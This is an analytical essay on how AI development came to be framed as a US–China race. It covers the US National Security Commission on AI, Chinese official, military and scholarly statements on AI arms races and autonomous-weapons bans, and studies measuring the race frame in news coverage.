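The commissioners wrote about "competition" throughout the report and did not describe AI development as a race. When they presented it, Schmidt said it did not answer the question of how far behind China was, and Work said they had tried "not to have a scorecard" (FedScoop's *China's lead on some aspects of AI doesn't mean it's ahead 'overall'*). They also set aside AGI, the one goal that might give a race something like a finish line. They could have included it under the Act's definition of AI, which the law firm Davis Wright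 Tremaine read as broad enough to cover general intelligence (*Defense Authorization Act Creates New Commission*, 2018).

Still, some of the commissioners' reasoning was consistent with the race framing. They wrote that AI would "shape the future of power" and that the country with the strongest economy, which would depend on AI, would be best placed to lead the world. They also wrote that AI "is not hidden in a top secret Manhattan Project", meaning only that nobody could claim to be surprised by it. Two years earlier, Sam Altman had reportedly told intelligence officials that China had an AI Manhattan Project, but the commissioners gave no sign of having looked into his claim.

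The commissioners wanted any restrictions on trade and research with China to be narrow and tied to specific threats, and they rejected a choice between cooperating and cutting all ties. They described extensive Chinese espionage, but also reported warnings from companies and universities that the United States would lose markets, talented people and knowledge of Chinese research if it separated fully from China. Their firmest proposal was to keep using export controls to protect the American and allied lead in chipmaking machines. About 90 percent of that industry was in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and the commissioners thought controls would work only if all three took part.

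They reversed the usual Cold War picture of private industry, in which government laboratories invented things and companies later sold them. Companies now made many of the major advances in AI, while the Pentagon struggled to buy the results. In one example, developers wrote an application in two weeks, then needed more than six months to get approval to share the data and up to another year for permission to run the application on an existing network. Such delays are a good reason to reform purchasing, regardless of China's AI industry.

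The commissioners also asked companies to share responsibility for national security. They acknowledged that some technology workers objected to military projects, but worried that debate would "paralyze AI development." They argued that inaction raised as many ethical problems as deployment, and thought AI could make attacks more precise and spare civilians. It might, but they offered no evidence that the ethical problems of inaction were as great as those of deployment.

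The commissioners thought American diplomats should be open to cooperating with China and Russia on AI safety. They suggested that American and Chinese researchers could begin with unofficial talks on making AI systems reliable. They were also considering an agreement not to let AI authorise nuclear launches. They did not see how anyone could verify arms control for AI, but thought a shared understanding might be worth having anyway. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

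The commissioners gave partly conflicting advice on accidents. They warned that some countries might lower their safety standards and adopt AI before it was ready. Yet they also told American agencies to field AI rapidly, saw benefits in doing so early in a system's development, and wrote that technical hurdles must not "serve as excuses for inaction". They tried to reconcile speed with safety by asking for more investment in testing. This could work if the testing kept up, but an official under pressure to move quickly could cite the report as support.

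### Conflicts of interest and closed meetings

Memos released by the NSCAI (2020) list the members of its working groups in May 2019. Schmidt, Moore and Horvitz, who made up the group on American leadership in research, all came from Google, its parent company or Microsoft. The group on national security applications included Catz and Jassy, whose companies, Oracle and Amazon, had been fighting in court over a large Pentagon cloud computing contract.

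In the interim report, the commissioners asked for several times more federal money for AI research, "significant investments" in the Pentagon's computing infrastructure (including cloud services), and faster purchases of commercial technology. All of this suited their employers, though that doesn't make it bad advice. Hurd and Kelly, who had no such employers, had also asked for more research money. The commissioners reported that the National Science Foundation would have to double its budget for basic AI research just to fund the best proposals it received.

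Asked about conflicts of interest, Work said that commissioners policed themselves by declaring when a subject affected their companies. He and Schmidt also tried to make every recommendation by consensus, so that "one person isn't able to tilt the playing field". Consensus would probably stop Amazon from gaining at Oracle's expense, but it does not guard against requests that all the companies would like. In the 2021 vote on the final report, Moore and Horvitz abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

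The commission's secrecy led to a lawsuit. In *U.S. AI Commission Releases Initial Report, Priorities Ignored, Secret Meetings Continue* (2019), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, complained that the commissioners had met privately 13 times. EPIC also objected that the initial report left out the risks of AI, the laws of war and escalation, which Congress had told the commission to consider. The second complaint was accurate but premature, since the report was only four pages long and mostly about procedure. The commissioners dealt with accidents, escalation and civil liberties in November.

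EPIC sued on 27 September 2019, after the commission ignored its request for records. The government argued that the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request official documents, did not apply to the commission. That December, Judge Trevor McFadden rejected the government's invitation not to read the law literally and ruled that it did apply (EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019)). In June 2020 he ruled that the commission also had to obey a law requiring federal advisory committees to hold open meetings and publish their papers. The commissioners held their first public meeting on 20 July 2020, 16 months after they started work (EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020)).

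EPIC obtained thousands of pages, many of them mundane, such as notes about commissioners' unfinished paperwork and emails about the November launch. EPIC (2020) pointed out that one document, a guide to good practice for advisory commissions delivered in early 2019, contained no recommendations about transparency or public participation. The working-group lists show that people from interested companies were shaping advice on the subjects closest to their business. They don't show that any company received special treatment, and the government withheld parts of the memos about the groups' discussions.

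### The final report and its influence

By March 2020, the commissioners were writing that they had always wanted to speed up American efforts "to win the AI competition" (NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020)). A year later, they presented the NSCAI's 756-page *Final Report* as a "strategy for winning the AI era". In the opening letter, Schmidt and Work warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete" (NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*). The commissioners may have used stronger wording because they were now trying to persuade Congress to adopt their recommendations.

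In June 2026, a Florida congressman went further and proposed an amendment in which Congress would find that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" (U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Congress would be stating as fact something it had not asked the commission to examine in 2018.

The commissioners made their advice easy to adopt by supplying draft laws and executive orders. In 2021 Stefanik, who had proposed the commission, and Jim Langevin, a Democrat, added nearly a dozen of its recommendations to the House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA*. This is the clearest evidence of the commission's influence, although most of these measures were meant to help the Pentagon adopt AI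 rather than to make major changes in national policy.

The commission's influence on the larger policies is harder to judge. It had called for more investment in chip research and manufacturing, and President Biden signed large chip subsidies into law in August 2022, but a worldwide chip shortage had also given Congress a strong reason to act. The export controls of October 2022 covered chip-making equipment, as the commissioners had wanted. But the United States imposed them before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to join, and the commissioners had warned in 2019 that acting alone would hurt American companies and barely affect China's ability to buy the equipment.

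The commissioners' recommendations on openness did worse. The commissioners had called high-skilled immigration important for quickly increasing the number of AI experts in the United States. In September 2025 the Trump administration put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use to work in the country.

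## Chinese official and scholarly responses

Chinese diplomats and scholars had been warning about an AI arms race for more than a year by November 2019, when the American commissioners called China their country's most serious strategic competitor. Over the same period, Chinese leaders and generals pressed for faster progress in AI, including military AI. Many Chinese officials were probably sincerely worried about an arms race but unwilling to give up any useful weapon to prevent one.

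### Fu Ying's speech and article

On 15 July 2018, Fu Ying gave a keynote speech at China's largest conference on international relations. Fu, a former vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain, was then vice-chair of the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature. She said that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed about AI's threat to mankind, that countries should "cooperate to preemptively prevent the threat of AI", and that China was interested in a leading role in writing norms for AI. The American analyst Gregory Allen quotes the speech in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019).

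In November 2019, Fu discussed AI with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt at a forum in Beijing. She developed her argument the next month in an article, *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity*. Fu (2019) wrote that neither China nor the United States could monopolise technological progress, and that treating their relationship as zero-sum would be "self-defeating". She argued that each country had something the other needed, because American companies led in technology, especially semiconductors, and China had the most users. She added that Chinese and American researchers had written 4,000 AI papers together in five years. She accepted that competition in science and industry was normal, but objected to making technology a field of strategic rivalry.

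Fu blamed American fears partly on a misreading of China's 2017 AI plan. She wrote that China wanted to become a global centre of innovation by 2030, not "the" only one. She thought Beijing should publish proper translations with its major documents. Her complaint is reasonable, since Chinese has no articles and an English translator has to choose between "a centre" and "the centre". But her summary leaves out the plan's broader goal of world leadership in AI by 2030, which an American could read correctly and still worry about.

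### The proposed ban on autonomous weapons

In April 2018, delegates from 84 countries met in Geneva under a UN convention on conventional weapons, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018). On 13 April the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". The campaign then counted China among 26 states that supported a ban. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel had rejected one.

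China attached a definition to its support. In a position paper a few days earlier, it had listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon, which Kania (2018) quotes in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. *CCW Report*, a record of the Geneva talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, confirms that the delegation repeated them aloud there. The third column gives an example of a weapon that each characteristic would exclude.

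| Characteristic | China's explanation | A weapon that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It can kill | A jamming drone |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | A drone whose operator approves each strike |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Anything with an off switch |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | A missile that can tell a tank from a bus |
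| Evolution | It learns by itself and exceeds human expectations | A drone whose software stays fixed after launch |

Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five characteristics in China's definition, because it could attack the soldiers who launched it and they could not switch it off. A swarm of drones that chose its own human targets would be legal under the ban if it had a working recall button. Allen calls the definition "bizarrely narrow" and says it would make the ban unnecessary and useless. China also wanted to ban only the use of such weapons, so every country could still develop them.

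The Chinese military uses a much wider definition. Its 2011 dictionary of military terms defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Many such weapons would fall outside the Geneva ban. On the day the delegation announced its position, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements were compatible because the ban would cover so little.

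Kania suggests two motives for the narrow definition. It kept China's options open, and by publicly supporting a ban, China could put pressure on democracies, where voters care more about the issue. She also suggests that the Chinese military may sincerely oppose weapons it could not control, because its commanders prize central control and hesitate to give even human subordinates much freedom. Such commanders could support this ban and still want autonomous weapons that they can control.

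China's position also shifted, in a way that is hard to explain. In 2016 it supported a legally binding protocol like the one on blinding laser weapons. Its April 2018 paper dropped that support, but its delegation called for a ban a few days later. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides the weapons into two categories. It calls systems with all five characteristics "unacceptable" and says countries should prohibit them. It calls highly autonomous systems "acceptable" if they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time, and would let each country decide how to regulate them.

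### Arms-control specialists, scholars and executives

Arms-control specialists were more pessimistic than Fu about cooperation. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019) for an American foundation, the Stanley Center. In a section on arms racing, the paper quotes Stephen Hawking's remark that governments seemed to be in an AI arms race, and notes that about a dozen governments had published AI strategies in two years. The association expected "an algorithm race between AI powers", comparable to the Soviet–American arms race, and considered an agreement to control algorithms unlikely, given relations between the major powers.

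The association compared military AI to electricity, which nobody could ban a country from using, and concluded that arms control would be very difficult. Other scholars use the same comparison to question the term "arms race". The association still considered a legal framework urgent, and raised questions such as whether a commander should have to activate a machine because it reacts faster than a person.

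In October 2018, the association's vice-president, Yang Yi, had told the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, that the spread of military AI was an irresistible trend and would change the meaning of strategic stability, as Yang (2018) reported in *专家:人工智能造就全新作战模式 要准确把握趋势*. Huang (2019) predicted in *人工智能与未来十年的国际关系*, written for Chinese readers, that AI would set off a new round of arms racing. He also thought it would make Western countries more willing to attack smaller ones, though it would not fundamentally change the military balance for the time being.

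Other scholars adopted the race frame with some pride. In July 2018 Xue Lan of Tsinghua University presented a report in which his colleagues found China "in a race of 'two giants'" with the United States. They ranked China first in AI papers, patents and venture capital. The report, which Allen summarises, also openly described weaknesses in hardware and algorithms. By its count, China had 977 top AI researchers and the United States had 5,518. More than half of China's AI papers had foreign co-authors, so "race" does not describe the research well.

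In a November 2018 lecture, Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told senior legislators that American companies had "seized the innovative high ground", and that US sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE showed why China needed its own chips and basic software. In DigiChina's translation, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, he also described a "devil camp" of people who believe AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons and might trigger a third world war. He was reporting other people's views, but the lecture still presented the warning to Chinese legislators.

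Jack Ma, the chairman of Alibaba, is the best-known executive to criticize AI rivalry. Allen reports that Ma told the 2019 Davos forum he feared competition over AI could lead to war. In the remarks Allen quotes, Ma was vaguer and blamed technology more than competition, saying that the first two technological revolutions had caused the two world wars and that a third revolution was coming. Kai-Fu Lee had rejected the arms-race reading of his own book a few months earlier.

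### Xi Jinping on cooperation and competition

On 17 September 2018, President Xi Jinping sent a message to the World Conference on Artificial Intelligence, a Chinese event with foreign guests. He wrote that AI raised legal, security, employment and ethical problems that countries had to discuss together, and that China was ready to work with others and "share the benefits".

Six weeks later, on 31 October, he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, that AI was a strategic technology that would help China "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition". He said China had to occupy "the high ground in critical and core technologies" and keep those technologies in its own hands. The wording comes from DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the official Chinese account.

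Xi may have been sincere on both occasions. The Obama White House had also wanted both American leadership and international exchange. Most of the Politburo speech is about factories, hospitals, schools and public services, and Xi asked for research on AI's legal and ethical problems and for systems that are "secure, reliable, and controllable". But the published account has nothing about an arms race or cooperation with other countries on its risks. If Xi considered an AI arms race a major danger, a private briefing for China's top leaders would have been a natural place to raise it, although the account may leave out sensitive remarks.

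### The Beijing AI Principles

On 25 May 2019, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, a list of 15 principles for the development, use and governance of AI. One calls for global cooperation "so as to avoid malicious AI race". Another encourages research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance endorsed the list.

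Zeng Yi, the lead drafter of Beijing's AI ethical standards, presented them as an invitation to foreigners to cooperate. He told Xinhua that only global coordination could produce AI that benefits humanity and nature (*Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation*, 2019).

The word "malicious" limits the principle, because the drafters did not reject competition or explain what makes a race malicious. A government could therefore endorse the principle and still compete without restraint. The principles also have no means of enforcement, but neither do most ethics codes for AI, and the drafters did not have to mention a race. They evidently expected important Chinese institutions to sign a statement against one, and those institutions did.

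### Military writing on "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese officers and officials call the next stage of war "intelligentized", meaning that it will depend on AI as "informationized" warfare depends on computers and networks. PLA writers use the term loosely, and some of them developed their ideas in the workshops on AlphaGo. By 2019 the term had appeared in the government's defence white paper, where China described a historic change in "international military competition" and said that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon", according to CSIS, a Washington think tank.

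At the Xiangshan Forum in October 2018, which Allen attended, Major General Ding Xiangrong said that China wanted to use the new technology to "narrow the gap" with the most advanced militaries. The next day, an executive of the arms company Norinco predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025, that nobody would fight on future battlefields, and that an "AI cluster" might replace a human-dominated command structure.

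One idea in these circles was "leapfrogging". A Chinese scholar told Allen that the United States would probably spend too much on aircraft carriers and other mature systems and too little on new ones that could make them obsolete. China had less to protect, so it could move to AI faster. This is an optimistic race argument because it treats being behind as an advantage. China was acting on this idea. In early 2018 its National University of Defense Technology set up two research centres for AI and unmanned systems, which soon had more than 200 research staff. A Chinese company had also sold the United Arab Emirates an armed helicopter drone that it advertised as able to carry out "targeted precision strikes" autonomously.

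Advertising is weak evidence of what a weapon can do. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) found it difficult to evaluate the sophistication of weapons labeled "autonomous" or "intelligentized". Most of the progress built on China's existing strengths in drones and missiles. An arms salesman also has a commercial interest in telling foreign officers that robot war is inevitable.

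### What officials told Gregory Allen in private

Allen made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met diplomats, heads of military AI laboratories, think tank scholars and executives. His CNAS report is valuable because it shows that many of them repeated Fu's concerns outside public events. One official feared that AI would "lower the threshold of military action", because a state that risks only machines may be quicker to attack. Others worried that AI systems would make misunderstandings and unintended escalation more likely, because countries had no agreed norms for using them. A senior scholar at a PLA think tank supported something like arms control for AI in cybersecurity and military robots, but thought it would be uniquely hard because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is difficult to monitor.

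These worries are specific enough to require thought, and the scholar volunteered the main objection to his own proposal, so they are more convincing than general appeals for harmony. Still, the officials knew they were talking to an American analyst who would report back to Washington, and their private remarks may also have been diplomacy.

Some of the ideas Allen heard may also have come from his own work. In September 2018 an influential government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, published a white paper that urged Beijing to "avoid Artificial Intelligence arms races among countries". The white paper also summarized a report on AI and national security that Allen had co-written for Harvard a year earlier. The arms-control association likewise relied on Hawking, Nick Bostrom and a British scholar of war. Concerns drawn from foreign sources can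 still be sincere, but this borrowing means that Chinese and American warnings are not fully independent of each other.

### Three readings

The simplest reading is that Chinese officials were sincerely worried. This explains the private remarks and, even better, the white paper, which advised the Chinese government. China's military research is consistent with this reading, because a state that fears an arms race can still join it for fear of falling behind. Allen makes this point and calls such behaviour common in the history of international relations. The UN definition is harder to reconcile with sincere worry, because China proposed to ban almost nothing.

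A second interpretation is that the warnings were diplomacy meant to slow a stronger rival. In 2018 the United States led in chips, software and top researchers, and China depended on access to all three. Talk of shared dangers and mutual benefit could discourage both American military projects and trade restrictions. The UN proposal fits this interpretation less well than it first seems to, because a ban too narrow to restrict Chinese weapons would not restrict American ones either. It could slow the United States only indirectly, by encouraging campaigners and embarrassing a government that opposed it. China may have made the proposal simply for good publicity.

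The third reading is that Chinese institutions disagreed, with diplomats seeking norms, the military seeking weapons, and Norinco seeking customers. Kania warns that there may be "daylight" between the diplomats and the military, and the changes in China's UN position between 2016 and 2018 look like the result of disagreement between ministries. But views did not divide neatly by institution. Scholars from PLA think tanks told Allen they were worried, while Fu, according to the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, believed that a lead in AI technology would quickly become an overwhelming advantage on the battlefield.

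Several kinds of evidence could separate these readings:

- **Restraint that costs something.** If China gave up a weapon its armed forces wanted, or accepted inspections, that would strongly support sincere worry. Its UN proposals of 2018 and 2022 offered neither.
- **Warnings to Chinese audiences.** Diplomacy aimed at a rival needs only foreign listeners. The 2018 white paper and Huang's article count against that reading, but Xi's Politburo speech gives the sincere reading little help.
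- **Behaviour after catching up.** A government that wanted limits only because it was behind should lose interest in them as the gap closes.
- **Drafting records.** Minutes showing who wrote the UN definition, and who objected, would reveal a split between institutions. They are also the least likely of these to become public.

A mixture of the first two readings seems most likely on the evidence so far. Officials feared accidents and escalation, and also saw that cooperation on the American terms of 2018, with open trade and open research, suited China very well.

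### Translation and selection

English readers depend on others to select and translate these statements. DigiChina, an American translation project, noted that official media covered Xi's Politburo speech in much less detail in English than in Chinese. Readers who relied on the official English coverage would therefore have missed much of what he said about competition.

American translators can err in the other direction, since they have good reason to pick documents about strategy and security. Allen's summary that "China" saw AI as a race of two giants comes from one university's report. Readers could also confuse two different people called Zeng Yi, the Norinco executive who looked forward to robot war and the scientist who drafted the Beijing principles. The principles themselves exist in more than one English version. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing AI Principles*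 (2019), as printed in a journal, dates their release to 28 May instead of 25 May.

Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed the open letter against autonomous weapons, only three worked at Chinese institutions, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The low number could mean that Chinese researchers cared less, that few had seen the letter, or that they thought it unwise to sign a foreign petition about weapons.

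### Statements of autumn 2026

Chinese officials were still making Fu's argument in 2026. On 14 September, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the global governance of AI, according to Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. He was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for slower AI development but wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead over China. The day before, President Trump had said that whoever wins the AI race "wins".

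In the same article, Xin Qiang of Fudan University argued that AI governance should not be used to lock in existing technological advantages. In 2018, Kania had raised a similar concern about China, wondering whether it would use talks on autonomous weapons to condemn American efforts without restraining its own.

According to *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion article by Edemilson Paraná in the state weekly Beijing Review, Xi and Trump met in Washington from 23 to 25 September and agreed that the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other" and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Paraná criticises talk of a race but accepts that the rivalry is real and will not soften.

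Xi's language at home has not softened. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China had to "win superiority in the field of AI", in CSET's translation. Beijing thus still talks of cooperation abroad and competition at home, as it did in 2018, even though China has narrowed the gap with the United States to some months. This is mild evidence against the idea that Beijing wanted cooperation only because it was far behind. The evidence is only mild because China is still behind and still wants the United States to lift its export controls on chips.

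According to US officials, the two governments have also agreed to set up a formal dialogue, possibly with a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. Such a channel would be a better test of both governments than their speeches, because a country makes a concession when it tells its main rival about its own AI accidents.

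## How common the race frame was in the press

American news outlets published more and more articles that described AI as a race during the 2010s, mainly because they published more about AI. The share of AI articles that described it this way peaked in 2015, two years before China's AI plan and Putin's remark. Researchers found the description in roughly 1 to 7 percent of AI articles, depending on how they searched and what they counted as a race.

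Most of this evidence comes from two studies by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that works on security and emerging technology.

### Three outlets, coded by hand

CSET's *Mainframes* (2020) used more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI from 2012 to 2019, drawn from the news agency Reuters, the military news site Defense One and the journal *Foreign Affairs*. Human coders looked for a "competition frame", meaning any passage that presents work on AI as a contest among countries, companies or other rivals. "Arms race", "Sputnik moment", "battle for talent" and "AI rivalry" all counted. The competition frame is broader than the race frame, because rivals can compete for engineers for decades without anyone winning.

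CSET also recorded why each article used the frame:

- **Motivation:** to argue for a change, as when an official says the country must spend more on AI because a rival is catching up.
- **Explanation:** to describe the world, as when a reporter writes that two companies are competing.
- **Critique:** to object to the frame itself.

Explanation was by far the most common purpose, though the shares of motivation and critique grew. Both were more common in Defense One, which publishes opinion as well as news, than in Reuters. Among Americans, CSET most often linked motivation to people from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense. This fits with how executives and officials cited China when they wanted money or lighter rules. Abroad, CSET most often linked motivation to the French and Russian governments. China's government may be missing because CSET used only English-language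 articles.

Ghosh and Loustaunau, two consultants, used CSET's articles to train software to detect the frame. Their paper, *RheFrameDetect* (2021), gives the underlying counts. The frame appeared in 249 of 3,496 AI articles from Reuters, 43 of 537 from Defense One and one of 55 from *Foreign Affairs*, or about 7 percent overall. Reuters supplied 85 percent of the articles, so any trend in the total mostly reflects its coverage.

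To check the coding, a second person independently coded a tenth of the documents. The coders agreed on 97 percent of documents and 87 percent of paragraphs. Most paragraphs don't contain the frame, so coders would often agree by chance. If these figures are simple percentages, two people who each marked 7 percent of paragraphs at random would also agree about 87 percent of the time. The document counts are therefore more trustworthy than the paragraph counts.

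CSET found that the number of articles using the race frame had grown since 2012, but their share of all AI articles had peaked in 2015. It concluded that reporting on AI had become "more sophisticated and diverse". The falling share is evidence of diversity but not of sophistication, since a large increase in routine product news would also have lowered it.

### Millions of articles, searched by computer

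The second study covered far more articles in much less detail. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) used the news database LexisNexis to search 7.9 million articles published by 325 American sources between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI and searched those for phrases typical of four frames: competition, "killer robots" (weapons that attack without human supervision), "world without work" (AI replaces human labour) and "economic gold rush" (AI creates enormous wealth).

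| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year the share peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

An article that used two frames counts once toward each frame's total. At least one of the four frames appeared in 3,207 articles, or 2.6 percent of those that mentioned AI.

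As a share of articles about AI, the competition frame was no more common in 2020 than it had been on average over the previous eight years. More than 40 percent of its uses came in 2020, but if those 728 articles were 1.3 percent of the year's total, there were about 56,000 AI articles that year, nearly half of all those in the nine-year period. The other eight years had 974 uses in about 70,000 articles, or 1.4 percent. Some of the growth in articles may not be real, because Imbrie and colleagues did not adjust for changes in which sources LexisNexis carried.

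This helps explain why people thought the frame was taking over. Someone who followed AI news in 2018 would have seen many more headlines about a race than in 2013. There were also many more articles about voice assistants and company earnings, but these were less memorable.

People who opposed an arms race probably contributed to the 2015 peak. The killer robots frame peaked in the same year and was almost as common as the competition frame. That July, researchers released an open letter against autonomous weapons, and a news report that quoted its warning about an "AI arms race" could have matched both searches. If so, the race journalists meant changed more between 2015 and 2019 than how often they mentioned one. The letter named no country, but by 2018 many writers meant a contest between the United States and China. The counts can't confirm this because CSET did not record who was supposed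 to be racing whom in each year.

Imbrie and colleagues suggest another history, in which specialist foreign-policy outlets hardened their language between 2012 and 2015 and general outlets then followed. The dates don't support this well. If general outlets had adopted the frame after 2015, its share in the larger database should have risen, but it fell and then levelled out. In addition, most of the supposedly specialist articles came from Reuters, which supplies news to general newspapers.

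### Errors in the counts

The computer search counted an article only if a term such as "arms race", "battle", "competition" or "rivalry" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI. It would have missed "competition between the United States and China over AI", because the two terms are too far apart. It would have counted "AI companies face competition", which has nothing to do with a race between countries, and the December 2019 *Foreign Policy* headline "Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race", which rejects the frame.

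To estimate how many articles the search had missed, Imbrie and colleagues checked a sample of 250 AI articles without a match and found that six, or 2.4 percent, should have had one. About 122,000 articles had no match, so that rate implies about 2,900 missed articles, nearly as many as the search had found. Because the sample was small, the real number could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 6,000, spread over all four frames.

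The human coders found the competition frame much more often than the computer did, partly because they could recognise it in any wording and partly because they applied it very broadly. According to Ghosh and Loustaunau, they marked 649 articles, or 6.5 percent, in a sample of 9,984 AI articles from LexisNexis. They marked a television commentator's remark that Amazon was far ahead of everybody else in AI. They also marked a description of robots that failed to climb out of a car at a robotics contest, which is a literal competition rather than a frame.

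Both studies also counted rivalry between companies together with rivalry between countries. In *Contending Frames*, companies accounted for 56 percent of the organisations mentioned in articles with the competition frame, and the US government for 17 percent. Google was the most mentioned organisation and Donald Trump the most mentioned person. The share of AI articles about a race between countries must therefore be lower than the 6.5 percent the coders found, and may be lower than the computer's 1.4 percent.

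Including press releases lowers the competition frame's share of AI articles only slightly, from about 1.7 to 1.4 percent. PR Newswire, which distributes announcements for companies, was the largest single source of the frame, with 380 uses. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it supplied 30 percent of all uses. But the three services also supplied about 43 percent of all the AI articles, so their customers used the frame less often than journalists did. The frame's share was about 3 percent at *Forbes* and the *New York Times*, though even at the *Times*, killer robots were slightly more common, with 121 uses to 105 for competition.

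The database omits some important publications, including the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *MIT Technology Review* and The Verge. The *Journal* ran an article called "The New Arms Race in AI" in March 2018, and The Verge published the story about Putin that Elon Musk shared. Imbrie and colleagues recommend caution for this reason. Still, adding these four publications could not have raised the race frame's share from 1 or 2 percent to a majority.

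### Whether the frame was dominant

The competition frame was the most common of the four frames that CSET compared, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three combined. It was therefore dominant only among those four, which CSET chose for their variety. Another researcher might have chosen different ones.

*The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) examined 3,098 articles about AI published by the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* between January 2010 and May 2021. A computer sorted the articles into 14 groups by their vocabulary, and the researchers then named each group after its most typical words, so the frames were not chosen in advance. The group on China, international politics and AI competition ranked ninth, with 112 articles, or 3.6 percent. The largest group, on robots in culture, had 691. Among political subjects,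 the regulation and governance of AI had more than twice as many articles as competition with China.

This method has the opposite weakness to CSET's keyword search. Each article could belong to only one group, so a business story that mentioned a race in passing counted only as a business story. Some articles in the China group may have covered trade or security without describing a race. Even so, the result is close to the 3 percent that CSET's figures imply for the *Times*. Nguyen and Hekman say media attention to the rivalry began around 2016, and they connect it partly to talk of a new "arms race" or "AI cold war".

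On any of these counts, more than nine in ten AI articles did not use the race frame, so it did not dominate coverage of AI as a whole. The counts don't show that most articles had no frame at all, although Imbrie and colleagues sometimes put it that way. Many of the articles they checked were advertisements that presented AI as improving a product, which is also a frame because it selects what matters about AI.

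A small share of articles also doesn't mean the frame was unimportant. An article about a company's quarterly earnings has no reason to discuss international politics, and counting thousands of such articles makes the frame's share look tiny. A better test would use only articles about AI policy, or about AI in the United States and China, where the share was presumably much higher. The counts also give a press release the same weight as an article that senators read. A frame that appears in 2 percent of articles can still shape policy if policymakers remember those articles.

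### Other languages, government documents and Congress

There appears to be no published count of how often non-English newspapers used the race frame in 2017–2019. The nearest evidence for Germany is a study of 2,240 AI articles published in three newspapers between 2016 and 2021, as described in the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). The study found that 86 percent of the articles were positive about AI, with an emphasis on scientific innovation and economic modernisation. These articles could still have used the race frame, since a writer can be enthusiastic about AI and also urge Germany to catch up.

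In *A 'New Arms Race'?*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) compared the *Washington Post* with Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*. The Hong Kong paper presented AI as a driver of economic growth and global influence, while the American one was more critical of it. Both papers publish in English, so the comparison is weak evidence of what people in mainland China read.

American government documents discussed international rivalry more routinely than newspapers did. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) examined 63 federal documents on AI from 2016 to 2020. He found a geopolitical frame in 37, an innovation frame in 59 and an ethics frame in 57. Of the 37 documents with a geopolitical frame, 36 also had the other two. These shares are not comparable with those for the press, because a geopolitical frame need not involve a race and one paragraph in a long report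 was enough to count. Schiff was the only coder, and most of the documents came from the executive branch.

Researchers have counted how often Congress discussed AI, but apparently not how often members called it a race. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), AI came up more than three times as often in legislation, committee reports and Congressional Research Service reports in the 2019–2020 Congress as in the previous one. Talk of a race could therefore also have tripled without becoming a larger part of the discussion.

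The idea of an AI race was present in Congress before 2017. In autumn 2016, Senator Ted Cruz opened a hearing by warning against "ceding leadership" in AI to China, Russia and other governments, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026). By January 2026, Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, was complaining to a House subcommittee that it had become "commonplace" to talk about the need to win the AI race with China. He worried that members kept repeating this without a strategy. Roll Call found Republicans using the race to argue for less regulation and more coal power, and Democrats using it to argue for stricter controls on chip exports.

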